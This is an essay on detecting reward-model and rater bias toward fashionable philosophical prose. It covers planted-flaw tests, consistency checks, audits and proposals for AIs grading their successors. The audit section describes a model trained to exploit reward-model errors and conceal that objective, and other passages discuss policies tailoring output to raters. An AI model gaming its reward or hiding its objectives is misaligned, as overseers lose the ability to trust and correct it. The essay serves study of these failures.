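Anyone can make an argument worse by breaking a step in it, so a developer can know that one argument is worse than another without knowing whether their shared conclusion about, say, free will or blame is true. If a reward model scores the broken argument almost as high as the original when the prose is fashionable, something is wrong with the reward model.

### One argument in four versions

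The plain and dressed-up sleepwalker arguments differ only in their fashion cues. Adding the same flaw to each gives four versions. Here is the plain version with the flaw in its last step.

> It is unfair to blame people for what they could not have avoided. A sleepwalker who knocks over a vase could not have avoided it. So it is unfair to make the sleepwalker pay for the vase.

The argument moves from premises about blame to a conclusion about payment. People sometimes owe money for damage that wasn't their fault, so the argument needs another premise to connect the two. A reader can see that the conclusion doesn't follow without deciding whether the sleepwalker should have to pay.

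Suppose a reward model gives the four versions these invented scores. ("Sound" means only that nobody has planted a flaw. Frankfurt's objection still applies to all four.)

| | Sound | Flawed | Penalty for the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Dressed up | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Gain from dressing up | 0.15 | 0.35 | |

Adding fashion cues raises the sound argument's score by 0.15 and the flawed one's by 0.35, which cuts the penalty for the flaw from 0.30 to 0.10. A policy that starts with the plain flawed argument would gain more by adding the cues (0.35) than by repairing the flaw (0.30).

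Part of the effect could come from the scale, because scores near the top have less room to differ. Converting the scores to log-odds allows for this, and the penalty then falls by about half (from 1.25 to 0.64) instead of two thirds. But the dressed-up flawed argument outscores the plain, sound one on any scale.

The same texts should also go to philosophers, who need plenty of time and shouldn't see the reward model's scores. Each philosopher should rate only one version of a given argument, or the purpose of the test will be obvious. Suppose they agree with the reward model about the plain versions but give the dressed-up ones 0.75 and 0.50. Dressing up the flawed argument then raises its score by 0.10 with the philosophers and 0.35 with the reward model. The 0.10 is rater error, since the reasoning is no better, and the remaining 0.25 is model error. The test can therefore detect both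 kinds of error and roughly measure each.

The test would need only about 200 ratings. If marks for a given version vary with a standard deviation of 0.25, about 50 ratings of each of the four versions, spread over several dozen arguments, would give an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.20 in the penalty. At the LMCA raters' pace, this would take between 17 and 50 hours.

The closest precedent is *RM-Bench* (2024), which tests reward models on questions with known answers. Each right and wrong answer appears in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists). As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, the original answers are in the most elaborate style, a language model writes the plainer versions, and matching each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine pairs. "Normal" accuracy covers pairs in the same style,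 and "hard" accuracy covers pairs where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

The invented reward model would get both same-style comparisons right, since 0.70 is higher than 0.40 and 0.85 is higher than 0.75. It would fail only the hard comparison. It would therefore score perfectly on a test set that always compared plain with plain and dressed-up with dressed-up.

*RM-Bench* wouldn't work for philosophy. Its 1,327 questions, by the count in *RightDiff* (2026), are about chat, maths, code and safety. It varies length and formatting but not jargon or citations, and since it tests only reward models, it can't detect rater error. But LMCA already contains half of a suitable test: two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument that are nearly the same, except that one attacks the wrong premise. Someone would only have to write a fashionable version of each. In the 2025 version of the dataset,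 279 positions had at least two rated critiques, and there may be more pairs like this among them.

### Catching the flaw for the right reason

A rater who gives the dressed-up flawed argument a low mark may not have noticed the flaw. A philosopher who dislikes jargon might mark it down for the style alone. Raters should therefore say what is wrong with an argument as well as scoring it.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides datasets that make this comparison possible in fields such as medicine, maths, science and programming. Each dataset includes correct and flawed solutions, with experts' notes on the mistakes. Some mistakes came from models that had got a question wrong, and the researchers or their experts introduced others on purpose. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o did about as well as Claude Opus 4 at telling whether a solution was flawed,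 but worse at identifying the flaw.

The hardest cases were bad arguments for correct conclusions. When models and human experts examined flawed arguments about whether a computer program worked, the best model identified the flaw 77% of the time and the experts 60%. When Recchia and colleagues kept only the arguments that reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, these figures fell to 40% and 26%. The task itself may explain some of the difficulty, since skilled programmers often disagreed about how to describe what was wrong.

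This matters for philosophy because a rater will often read a flawed argument for something they already believe. The four-version test should include many such arguments. If the testers plant flaws only in arguments for unpopular views, the raters will look more careful than they are.

Planted flaws are also somewhat artificial. Recchia and colleagues point out that the mistakes in their datasets may differ from those of a model trained to deceive or to win debates. Planted flaws may likewise differ from the mistakes of a policy trained on philosophers' ratings. More basically, testers can plant only the kinds of flaw that philosophers already recognise. If a whole field accepts some bad form of inference, no one will think to plant it. The test also misses any error that raises all four scores equally, such as a bias toward arguments about a fashionable topic.

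### Repeating the test during training

If the reward model isn't retrained, it will always give the same four texts the same scores, so testers need new texts from the policy to learn anything new as training proceeds. At each checkpoint, an editor could sample the policy's arguments, write a plain version of each, and plant a flaw in both versions.

In a hypothetical run, the policy's arguments average 0.50 at the start of training as written and 0.48 after plain rewriting. Later, they average 0.80 as written and 0.55 after rewriting. The score has risen by 0.30 for the original versions but by only 0.07 for the rewritten ones. If the penalty for planted flaws has also shrunk in the original versions, the new style is hiding mistakes as well as raising scores. If AIs that philosophers have graded go on to grade their successors, as the researcher Carl Shulman has proposed, the testers could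 repeat the test for each generation.

The test depends largely on the editor, who might delete a citation that the argument needs or leave in a cue that no one has recognised. A second philosopher could check that the plain version keeps every step of the reasoning. Unrecognised cues are harder to deal with, because a heavily optimised policy is likely to find some.

### Consistency

Another way to test a model is to compare its answers with each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) develops this idea for cases that are too hard for people to evaluate, such as some chess positions. Even if nobody knows the right answers, people can still know how those answers must be related.

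ACCoRD, the consistency benchmark from Cooper and colleagues, applies this to conceptual questions. The researchers ask a model for the probability of a claim A, and ask another copy of the same model for the probability that A and B are both true. A and B can both be true only if A is true, so P(A) must be at least P(A and B). Let A be the claim that it is unfair to blame the sleepwalker, and B the claim that blame requires the ability to do otherwise. If the model gives A a probability of 0.55 and the combination 0.65, its answers are inconsistent.

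*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) also includes a lower limit, because P(A and B) can't be less than P(A) + P(B) − 1. If A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.7, then P(A and B) must lie between 0.3 and 0.6. Under the paper's formula for a claim and its consequence, the same gap is a larger violation near zero, so giving the claim 0.07 and the consequence 0.02 is about 2.4 times as bad as giving them 0.55 and 0.50.

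ACCoRD has close to 14,000 constraints of 18 types, which models wrote and an automated pipeline checked. Cooper and colleagues then checked and approved 567 of them, and only these count towards their index. They treat a model's inconsistency on a set of questions as a good sign that, by default, one can't trust its reasoning about those questions.

Fashion could cause some inconsistencies. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people thought that a woman with a history of activism was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, because the added detail fitted the story. Adding a fashionable theory to a philosophical claim might also make it seem more likely, even though the two together can't be more likely than the claim alone. Researchers could write the theory once in plain words and once in the current jargon, and see whether the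 reward model makes this mistake more often with the jargon. Giving philosophers the same questions would show whether they make it too.

But a model can follow a fashion without contradicting itself. An Oxford philosopher in 1955 could have been 95% sure that most philosophical problems are confusions about words, and have adjusted every other belief to fit. Suppose we give each way the world might be a weight, so that the weights sum to one, and let the probability of a claim be the total weight of the cases where it is true. The resulting probabilities satisfy every constraint of this kind, even if nearly all the weight is on the fashionable view. So ACCoRD can reveal some model error, and some rater error if experts take the test, but it cannot detect a coherent fashion.

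ACCoRD also asks for beliefs, while a reward model scores arguments. A check better suited to reward models would look for double standards. Researchers could take an objection that damages two rival views equally and see whether the model scores it higher against the unfashionable one. People would have to judge, and agree, that the damage is equal, and a model that overrates the objection in both cases would still pass.

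### The Counterexample Game

Definitions are easier to test than most philosophical claims because one clear case can refute them. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models play a game that starts with a simple definition, such as "A game is an activity done for fun". One model describes a case that the definition gets wrong, another copy of it or a different model repairs the definition, and the process repeats. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote the starting definitions for 20 concepts.

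Five people with expertise and Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, then rated 60 counterexamples that Opus had written. On average, the people judged 32% of them valid, while Opus judged 60% valid.

All six accepted the counterexample of a stressed professional poker player who isn't having any fun, because poker is still a game. Opus also accepted children's make-believe with no fixed rules as a counterexample to a later definition, saying that developmental psychologists and game theorists count it as a game. Four of the five people disagreed. The rubric for LMCA critiques gives no credit for such an appeal to authority. The human raters' comments were often just brief intuitive verdicts, such as "classic!".

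In most of the disagreements, Opus accepted a counterexample that the person rejected. Out of 300 pairs of a human verdict and an Opus verdict, only Opus accepted the counterexample in 96, and only the person did in 12. When Opus accepted a counterexample, an individual expert rejected it 53% of the time, but when Opus rejected one, the expert agreed 90% of the time. A developer could sensibly use such a judge to throw out bad counterexamples. Rewarding a policy for every counterexample the judge accepts would be a mistake, because more than half of the rewards would go to ones that a typical expert rejects.

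The judge was too generous, but that doesn't mean it had bad taste. Its agreement with the experts' majority verdict (68%) was within the range for pairs of experts (57% to 78%). The result is good evidence that the model made errors, but it doesn't show that fashion caused them.

In a longer version, models from three companies took turns at random for 50 rounds. The average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Its accuracy, as rated by Opus, rose a little in the first two rounds and then levelled off, while its conciseness rating fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. The share of counterexamples that Opus judged valid fell from 48% to 9%. Many of the repairs seem to have addressed problems that didn't exist, and the definitions turned into lists of special cases.

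This experiment shows that philosophical writing can look more careful round after round without getting any better. It isn't a case of overoptimization, because no one trained a policy. The weak point is that only Opus judged the accuracy of the definitions, and Opus also accepted too many counterexamples. A developer could run a similar test on a policy by giving it objections to its own arguments and having philosophers judge whether the revisions are better or just longer.

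This test would not detect a taste that the experts share. The five raters were Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students, all at the University of Texas at Austin. Drucker and Mahowald note that Wittgenstein used games as his example of a concept that resists definition. A rater's reaction to the make-believe case may depend partly on whether their teachers agreed with him.

### Raters from other traditions

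The five raters in Texas share a university, and the four main raters of LMCA share an employer. A panel trained elsewhere could reveal tastes that neither group would notice in itself. It might consist of specialists in classical Indian or Chinese philosophy, or in recent French and German thought.

A difference between two panels doesn't show which is right. The outsiders might ignore a citation to Strawson because it adds nothing, or because they don't know the debate. They might also be more impressed by unfamiliar terms than insiders are, as the humanities graduates were by Eriksson's meaningless equation.

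Planted flaws help test whether outsiders ignore fashion cues because they don't understand the argument. Suppose both panels take about 0.30 off the plain argument's score for its flaw, but adding fashion cues raises the flawed argument's score by 0.10 with the insiders and by almost nothing with the outsiders. The outsiders follow the argument well enough to find the mistake, so ignorance is a poor explanation of their indifference to the cues. If they had taken off only 0.05 for the flaw, we couldn't tell whether ignorance explained it.

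A fairer version of the test would rewrite the argument twice, once in each panel's own style. If each panel gives extra marks only to its own style, both are following a fashion and neither is neutral. A reward model trained on the combined ratings would still learn some of both preferences, but it would reward each style less than a model trained only on that style's own panel.

The test targets rater error, and it has two main gaps. Philosophers in different traditions increasingly read the same journals and attend the same conferences, so they may share fashions. They may also disagree for good reasons. A Buddhist philosopher who marks down an argument because it assumes a lasting self is objecting to its content, not its style. Agreement between traditions that developed largely apart is more informative. The Nyāya school of classical India and Aristotle both counted it a fault to offer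 a reason that needs proof as much as the conclusion does, so that rule is hard to dismiss as a local habit.

Language models might eventually provide a cheap version of this test. In the talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Owain Evans suggests training some models only on Western texts and others only on Chinese texts, all written before the two civilisations shared much knowledge. A researcher could then compare how the models rate the same argument, though there may not be enough early text to train either kind of model to judge arguments well.

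### Checking against the arguments that lasted

The main idea of Evans's talk is to train models only on texts from before a chosen date. One use would be to see whether such a model can reinvent later ideas that "we know to be good", such as the web or quantum computing.

The same method could test raters. A researcher would train a reward model on the judgements of philosophers around 1930, as far as book reviews and letters record them, have it score arguments from the next few years, and check which of those arguments philosophers still rely on. The test targets rater error, because a reward model could predict its raters perfectly and still fail it.

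Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability", published in 1931, explained how to measure people's degrees of belief by the bets they would accept. It had little influence for about two decades but is now a foundation of decision theory. At the time, many more philosophers were working on sense-data, such as patches of colour, which we were supposed to perceive directly instead of physical objects. Few philosophers believe in sense-data today. If the reward model scored typical papers on sense-data well above Ramsey's essay, that would suggest it had learned the philosophical taste of Ramsey's time.

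Date-limited models now exist. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents a smaller one with an earlier cutoff. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) covers Polish texts from before 1918, and its review of other work includes ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024.

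None of these models is ready to judge philosophy, and size is not the only reason. Newer text gets into the training data because library records often misdate old books and later editors add introductions and footnotes. Despite filtering, talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. For this test, the training that made talkie into a chatbot is a bigger problem. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers during that training, which brought in a present-day model's taste where the test needs the taste of 1930. The training left an earlier version writing in listicles. The team hopes to use models limited to old texts as the judges in future.

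Asking a current model to pretend that it is 1930 would be worse than using a date-limited model, one trained only on text from before a chosen date. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig et al., 2026) points out that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, and a current model has read decades of discussion about which arguments succeeded. In *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu et al., 2026), a benchmark on English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, models trained only on historical text did best when the researchers measured the probability the models assigned to each answer, but they couldn't compete with commercial models at writing answers. This suggests that a date-limited model is better used to score existing arguments than to write new ones.

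An argument's survival may also depend on fashion. The arguments philosophers still discuss are the ones their teachers taught them, and their teachers chose partly by taste. Libraries and publishers also had to keep the texts. Yakura and colleagues note that archives reflect selective preservation, and Evans describes a "shadow of the future" on old data, because what people store depends on what they care about later. An excellent argument that an unknown philosopher made in 1931 may be missing from the data.

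Survival doesn't show that an argument is good either. Anselm's ontological argument has lasted more than nine centuries, and most philosophers think it fails. A stricter standard would count only objections that the criticized philosophers accepted. In 1902, Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege about a contradiction in Frege's system of logic, and Frege admitted at once that it shook the foundations of his life's work. Fashion is a poor explanation for such a concession. But these cases are rare and mostly involve logic, where raters' judgments probably need the least checking.

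A series of yearly models such as ChronoGPT would allow a test that doesn't depend on survival. A researcher could score the same four-version argument with a reward model built from each year's texts. The penalty for a plain logical flaw should stay roughly constant. If the bonus for saying "regulative control" appears after philosophers take up the term and shrinks when they tire of it, the bonus is probably fashion. The test would miss a bonus that never changed, and some changes would reflect real progress, such as a newly published objection to the argument.

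### Auditing a policy trained to exploit its reward model

These tests all examine judgements of arguments, but an audit examines the policy itself to find out what its training has taught it to pursue. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tried this at Anthropic on a model whose faults they had created.

Researchers invented 52 errors that a reward model might make, such as giving a recipe a higher score for including chocolate, whatever the dish. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up articles and research papers that presented these errors as real discoveries, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. The model also began to exploit the other five, which it had seen only in those documents. So it had learned a general tendency to do whatever its training indicated reward models would score highly. The researchers also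 trained it not to disclose this tendency.

Four teams who knew none of this then looked for anything concerning in the model and for its cause.

| Team | Access | How it found the cause | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | Inspected the model's internal features | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | Catalogued odd behaviour, then inspected internal features | 31 |
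| 3 | The same, but without the tool for inspecting features | Got the model to reveal key terms, then searched the data for them | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

All three successful teams found the made-up documents, which were one in 10,000 of the training texts they received. The first two teams used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret and shows which training texts activate each one. Team 3 started the model's reply with the opening of a secret note about what the model should avoid mentioning, then let the model continue. Some continuations mentioned reward models and a fictional Oxford study of their errors.

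Access to the training data seems to have mattered more than access to the model's internals. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search by meaning, using a small, publicly available model, would have found one of the documents among its top 20 results for the sentence that Team 1 used. Team 4, which didn't have the data, identified less than 15% of the strange behaviour it noticed and couldn't rule out that someone had simply trained the model to have each quirk. The team could still have succeeded, because the model would describe all 52 errors if someone asked about the Oxford study by name.

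A real policy trained on philosophers' ratings would be harder to audit in one respect, because its training data wouldn't list its raters' weaknesses. It could learn to cite Strawson just because arguments that did so scored well. *AuditBench* (Conmy, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 models with hidden behaviours and found that those trained on documents describing a behaviour were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations of it. Learning from rewards is closer to training on demonstrations. The auditors would have to look for patterns in the ratings themselves, for instance by checking whether arguments with famous names win more often than others of equal strength.

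But philosophers do complain in print about jargon, name-dropping and what referees want, and a language model has probably read many such complaints. A capable policy might therefore infer its raters' tastes and write to match them. One of the Anthropic tests could detect that. The researchers gave their model several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favor unnecessary code blocks, and then asked about a different article. The trained model sometimes put a code block in its answer. It did this less often when the article attributed the same kind of preference to other groups, such as mathematicians.

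For philosophy, the article could say that the raters on a grading panel like Spinoza, and the question could be about voting rules. If the answers mention Spinoza more often than they do when the article says some other group likes him, the policy is probably tailoring its answers to its raters. The test needs no answer key or access to the weights. It would miss a policy that had learned fashionable habits without learning who likes them, which is the more common way for a reward model's errors to spread.

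Whether an audit catches rater error depends on how people judge its findings. If the auditors report that a policy cites Strawson whenever it mentions blame, and the philosophers on the panel are embarrassed, the fault is model error and the developer can correct it. If the philosophers reply that any competent author would cite Strawson, the habit will stay unless someone outside the panel objects. Philosophers who test a company's model through its public interface have only the access that Team 4 had. They would also be looking for a habit that seems normal to them, unlike chocolate in the wrong recipe, which looks strange to any reader.

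## The proposal that philosophers grade AIs, which then grade their successors

Philosophers can audit an AI's arguments only as long as they can follow them. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Matthew Adelstein (who writes as Bentham's Bulldog) proposes getting past this limit by having philosophers grade AIs. Developers would use the grades to improve the AIs, which would then grade the next generation, and so on. If philosophers' tastes distort the first round of grades, the distortion could carry over to later rounds.

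### How the ladder would work

The plan relies on people being better at recognising good philosophy than at writing it. Adelstein's example is Derek Parfit, one of the most admired moral philosophers of the last century. Very few people could do philosophy at his level, but many more can tell that he did it very well. If that holds generally, a panel of philosophers can recognise arguments somewhat better than its own, and developers can train AIs to produce more of them. Those AIs can then judge work that the panel couldn't, and help train even better successors.

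Graders would mark how well an AI reasons and ignore whether they agree with its conclusion. Adelstein allows an exception for extreme cases, since an AI that concludes the Earth is flat must have reasoned badly somewhere. Developers could also train several different AIs to do the grading and compare the results. If the AIs are finding the truth, they should converge, and people could trust them on the subjects where they agree.

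Adelstein puts the chance that the world could in principle build AIs that get the important moral questions right, by this method or another, at about 60%. The proposal could fail if philosophical skill doesn't settle those questions. The ideal Kantian might be as good a philosopher as the ideal utilitarian, in which case better graders would never bring the two to agree. Adelstein replies that people already have philosophical knowledge that goes beyond formal skill. For example, philosophers plausibly know that logical positivism, the view that a statement has meaning only if it is true by definition or someone could check it by observation, is false.

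The example also counts against the worry about fashion. Logical positivism was very fashionable in the 1930s, and two of its most effective critics, Carl Hempel and W. V. Quine, had learned a great deal from the positivists. So philosophers can see the flaws in their own circle's fashions. But Quine gained much of his fame by disagreeing with his teachers, while an AI on the ladder is rewarded for pleasing its graders. It would be rewarded for refuting their shared assumptions only if they could recognise the refutation as good.

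### Recognising quality or recognising a style

Parfit is a convenient example because philosophers already agree that he was good. Most people who open one of his books have heard about it from a teacher, and the experiment with the Nobel laureate's paper suggests that an author's name can strongly affect how readers judge the work.

Experts have recognised some great philosophy late, though nobody can give an example that was never recognised. In 1879 Gottlob Frege published the system from which modern logic descends. The logician John Venn reviewed it the next year and judged it no match for George Boole's system. Because Frege didn't mention Boole, Venn supposed that he hadn't read him. Frege's notation was strange, and Venn, one of the best-qualified readers alive, didn't see what Frege had achieved.

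Graders are most reliable when they can point to a clear mistake. For each generation of AIs to improve on the last, graders would also have to tell an excellent argument from a slightly better one, where there may be no mistake to find.

Adelstein thinks it would be surprising if the ability to recognise better philosophy abruptly stopped at some level. But a gradual decline could also limit the total improvement. Suppose the first generation of AIs improves on the philosophers by one unit, and each later generation improves by 80% as much as the one before. The total improvement would then never exceed five units. Fin Moorhouse, interviewing Adelstein on a Forethought podcast, doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to.

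### Grading skill without grading agreement

Raters in Cooper and colleagues' dataset sometimes agreed about the strength of a critique while disagreeing about its conclusion, so grading for skill is at least partly possible. But philosophers disagree about what skill is. The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson prefers rigour to profundity, and recommends close connections to other disciplines and formal models where possible. *Must Do “Must Do Better” Better* (2025), a talk on these recommendations, accepts them as one fruitful way to do philosophy but disputes Williamson's understanding of the method. A panel that shared Williamson's standards would train AIs to build formal models even for questions that didn't need them.

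In a reply to *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, a reader imagines a language model trained to write in the style of Jacques Derrida. Analytic philosophers would call its output bad philosophy, and a committed phenomenologist would say the same about a model trained on analytic work.

Developers already face this problem. In *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, Clay (2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype that answers philosophical questions about AI research, and asks philosophers to help define good output. Pensatura sets out each argument's premises and how they support the conclusion, and it uses the proof-checking language Lean to check arguments it has formalised. Such a check could catch the sleepwalker argument that moves from blame to payment without support. But it couldn't show whether blaming people for what they couldn't avoid is unfair, so someone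 would still have to judge the premises.

The exception for absurd conclusions is risky too. Around 1785, Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay arguing that the law shouldn't punish sex between men, and it stayed unpublished until the twentieth century. Many of his contemporaries would have taken the conclusion as proof that his reasoning had gone wrong. The Forethought podcast discusses the same danger for AI, that people who select against moral conclusions that seem weird to them could lock in something mediocre. Graders could reduce this risk by using the exception only when they can also name the faulty step in the argument.

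### What the next generation inherits

A bias can grow from one generation to the next even if nobody adds to it. In the first hypothetical example, philosophers chose the fashionable, flawed argument over the plain, sound one 63% of the time. If the KL penalty is weak (β at 0.1) and the starting model writes the two arguments equally often, the optimal policy writes the flawed one over 99% of the time. If this AI then grades other models' arguments by how likely it would be to write them, it will favor the flawed argument much more strongly than the philosophers did.

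This kind of amplification removes the evidence that the first graders were unsure, which might have led someone to check. It doesn't turn good judgements into bad ones, because the flawed argument would have won either way.

The ladder assumes that AIs can recognise better work than they produce, and real AIs may not grade the way they write. The evidence on AI graders is mixed. Claude Opus 4.5 graded its own counterexamples too generously, but a few hundred expert ratings improved the Qwen judge. Adding fresh human grades at every generation would therefore make sense for as long as people can follow the arguments, though it wouldn't correct a taste that the human graders share.

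### When different models agree

The models will converge if they find the truth, but they could also converge for other reasons. Suppose three AIs each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they are right 93% of the time when all three agree. If all three have learned the prevailing answer from the same books, they always agree and are right only 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent on half the questions and shared on the other half, a unanimous answer is right 76% of the time.

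Developers train most large models on much of the same text, and AIs on the ladder might also share their first human graders. Agreement between separate ladders would be more informative if each started with a different panel of human graders.

Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* describes how the philosopher David Freeborn gave several AI models the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which asked professional philosophers for their views on standard questions. Comparing the models' answers with the philosophers' is one way to investigate why models agree with each other. About 59% of the philosophers accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if earlier causes determine everything they do. If the models all favoured compatibilism, they might just be repeating the majority view. Agreement on a view that most philosophers reject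 would be harder to explain that way, though it could still come from a quirk of training that the models share.

### Wei Dai and the hidden lag

When Wei Dai wrote *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, image generators often drew hands with six fingers or two thumbs, although they were good at most other things. Good examples of hands were a small part of the training data, and so are good examples of philosophy. Hands are easier to fix, because anyone can see a sixth finger and developers can photograph more hands. With philosophy, people can't easily tell whether an AI has improved, can't quickly produce more good examples, and don't understand well what makes the existing ones good. AI might therefore get better at science and technology much faster than at philosophy. In an interview with Forethought, Wei Dai discussed whether this lag is inevitable.

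An AI that only seems to improve at philosophy could be more dangerous than one that is plainly incompetent. Wei Dai points out in a comment that almost nobody trusts AIs to do philosophy while they are obviously bad at it. If they appeared to get better but hadn't, many more people would trust them and could be hard to dissuade. Training on expert ratings could easily produce this result, because it rewards whatever looks like progress to the experts. Scores on the index from Cooper and colleagues have risen steadily, but that would happen whether models were learning to reason or learning what such raters like.

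Wei Dai's preferred solution is to "solve metaphilosophy", or work out explicitly what philosophers do when they reason well, so that graders could rely less on taste. But in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Wei Dai reports not making much progress working alone. Wei Dai guesses that if nobody solves it in time, AI developers will filter the training data by their own taste in philosophy. One reader suggested fine-tuning a model on Parfit, David Lewis and Shelly Kagan's lectures on death. These are good philosophers, but they are also the ones a certain kind of department admires.

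Wei Dai also suggests an experiment in which researchers train a model purely to persuade, compare its weights with the original's, and use the difference to make an AI rely less on persuasion that isn't valid reasoning. But good arguments persuade people too, so subtracting everything the model learned might remove some of the AI's reasoning. Training the model to restyle arguments without changing their steps might work better, because it could then earn approval only through style.

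In a comment on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Wei Dai acknowledges a significant chance that solving philosophical problems well enough for a pretty good future won't be that hard, but thinks it would be unwise to rely on this.

### Carlsmith's more hopeful view

In the January 2026 essay, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, separates the question of whether an AI can do the kind of philosophy humans would endorse on reflection from the question of whether it will. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the ability and is more concerned about getting them to use it. Carlsmith sees this as mostly the same problem as getting good conceptual research of any kind out of a capable AI, and thinks people can make real progress on it now.

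On this view, an AI might know that Strawson's essay doesn't support a premise and cite it anyway because the citation earns a reward. Developers would then have some understanding to draw out, but Wei Dai fears that it may not be there. The two cases would call for different remedies. An easy first test would be to ask the AI to criticise its own citations. If it finds the problem when asked, the fault is at least partly in what training has rewarded.

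Carlsmith thinks philosophy may be especially hard to evaluate, mainly because it lacks feedback. Someone who forecasts distant events can practise on near ones, but ethics never gives that kind of feedback. People can see which views philosophers come to agree on, but those views may still be wrong. So even a panel that agreed on everything would not provide ground truth for the first round of the ladder.

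Many philosophical mistakes are also survivable, so Carlsmith would start with AIs that follow instructions safely and use them to help with the harder questions. Manipulation is one exception, because an AI that helps people think has to know which ways of changing their minds they would object to, including in cases they can't understand. Training a policy to impress its graders would prepare it poorly for this.

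### If philosophy has no single right method

Carlsmith writes about "human-like" philosophy instead of "correct" philosophy because some of it, especially ethics, may have no objectively right method. For example, there may be several ways to extend our moral concepts to the question of whether scientists may use pigs in medical experiments, none of them uniquely correct, and we could still care that an AI extends them in our way. Teaching it philosophy would then be more like raising someone in a culture than like teaching mathematics, and a reward model that learned philosophers' habits would have learned part of what it was meant to learn.

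If quality is just whatever experts would endorse on reflection, rater error is zero by definition, which is a serious challenge to the idea of rater error. But there is more than one kind of reflection, and rereading may not be enough. A philosopher could reread the sleepwalker argument with the added citation for a week and never discover that the citation had raised the mark.

One could therefore show the philosophers how fashionable phrasing influenced their marks, then compare their marks before and after. If they withdraw the extra marks, the effect was a fashion by their own standards. If they can explain what the phrasing contributes, it may be part of their practice.

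People can invent such explanations, and learning where a belief came from doesn't always undermine it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that people of his generation who studied at Oxford mostly accepted a sharp distinction between truths of meaning, such as "bachelors are unmarried", and truths about the world. Those who studied at Harvard, where Quine taught, mostly rejected it. Cohen had chosen Oxford over Harvard, and it disturbed him that he probably accepted the distinction because of this choice, but he didn't simply give it up.

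Cohen could at least defend the distinction without mentioning Oxford. So a better test may be whether an influence could serve as a reason in the argument itself. "Pigs can suffer" could be such a reason, but "This paper cites Strawson" could not, unless the paper used something Strawson had shown. An expert who endorses a preference but can't give such a reason for it is probably defending a fashion.

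If philosophy has no objective method, a chain of AIs grading their successors also becomes harder to trust. A more capable AI might better predict what people would endorse, but it is trained to earn good grades from the previous AI, whose way of doing philosophy may already have drifted. One reply to *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* suggests that people should therefore work out which approaches they endorse before they delegate to smarter agents. Different groups may endorse different approaches, so someone would also have to decide whose philosophy the AI should learn.

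### Shulman's plan

Carl Shulman proposes selecting AIs by their performance on checkable questions instead of starting from philosophers' grades. As the Forethought post describes it, developers would train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or general approaches to forming beliefs. The AIs might differ in how they weigh intuitions about particular cases against general principles, or simplicity against fit with the data. Developers would test them all in areas such as mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting, then put philosophical questions to the ones that did best. Adelstein considers this arguably the most promising plan.

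Testing AIs on predictions has a clear advantage over having philosophers grade AIs that then grade their successors, because jargon doesn't help anyone predict an election. An AI that treated famous names as proof would also do badly on questions that famous people often get wrong. But these tests can only remove habits that lower an AI's score.

Suppose developers try eight constitutions, one for each combination of three either-or choices. Only two of the choices affect accuracy on checkable questions. The third is whether to start from the intuition that everyone's welfare counts equally or the intuition that people owe more to their own families. Two constitutions would then tie for the highest accuracy but disagree about ethics.

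The plan's main weakness, as Adelstein acknowledges, is that the AIs with the best methods may not have the right starting intuitions. Adelstein hopes that training a superintelligence would also improve its intuitions. For instance, people neglect the scale of large problems partly because they can't picture large numbers, and an AI needn't have this limitation. That is plausible for mistakes that also show up on questions we can check, but no forecast would show whether favouring one's family is a mistake. Adelstein also expects AIs to pick up many of their intuitions from human writing, so they could pick up philosophers' fashions that way too.

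The methods might not transfer to philosophy either. Simple theories have often succeeded in physics. Utilitarianism is simpler than W. D. Ross's theory, which has several basic duties, but philosophers disagree about whether that is any reason to believe utilitarianism. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) sets out a more encouraging view, that philosophy is a non-natural science like mathematics. Carlsmith suggests that much of philosophy may extend clear reasoning in general, along with rules of thumb that have worked elsewhere, such as preferring simpler theories. If either view is right, doing well on checkable questions should be some evidence of philosophical ability.

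Developers could test part of this assumption by choosing the best constitutions using only mathematics and physics, then checking whether the same ones also did best at forecasting. If the method failed to transfer between subjects where answers can be checked, it would deserve little trust in philosophy. Even a method that passed this test could still start from bad moral intuitions.

Adelstein suggests using several of these plans and trusting the results where they agree. Philosophers' grades would not have shaped an AI chosen by Shulman's method, so its agreement with an AI from the ladder would be better evidence than agreement between two AIs from the same ladder. But it would probably have learned from the same human writing as the AIs from the ladder.
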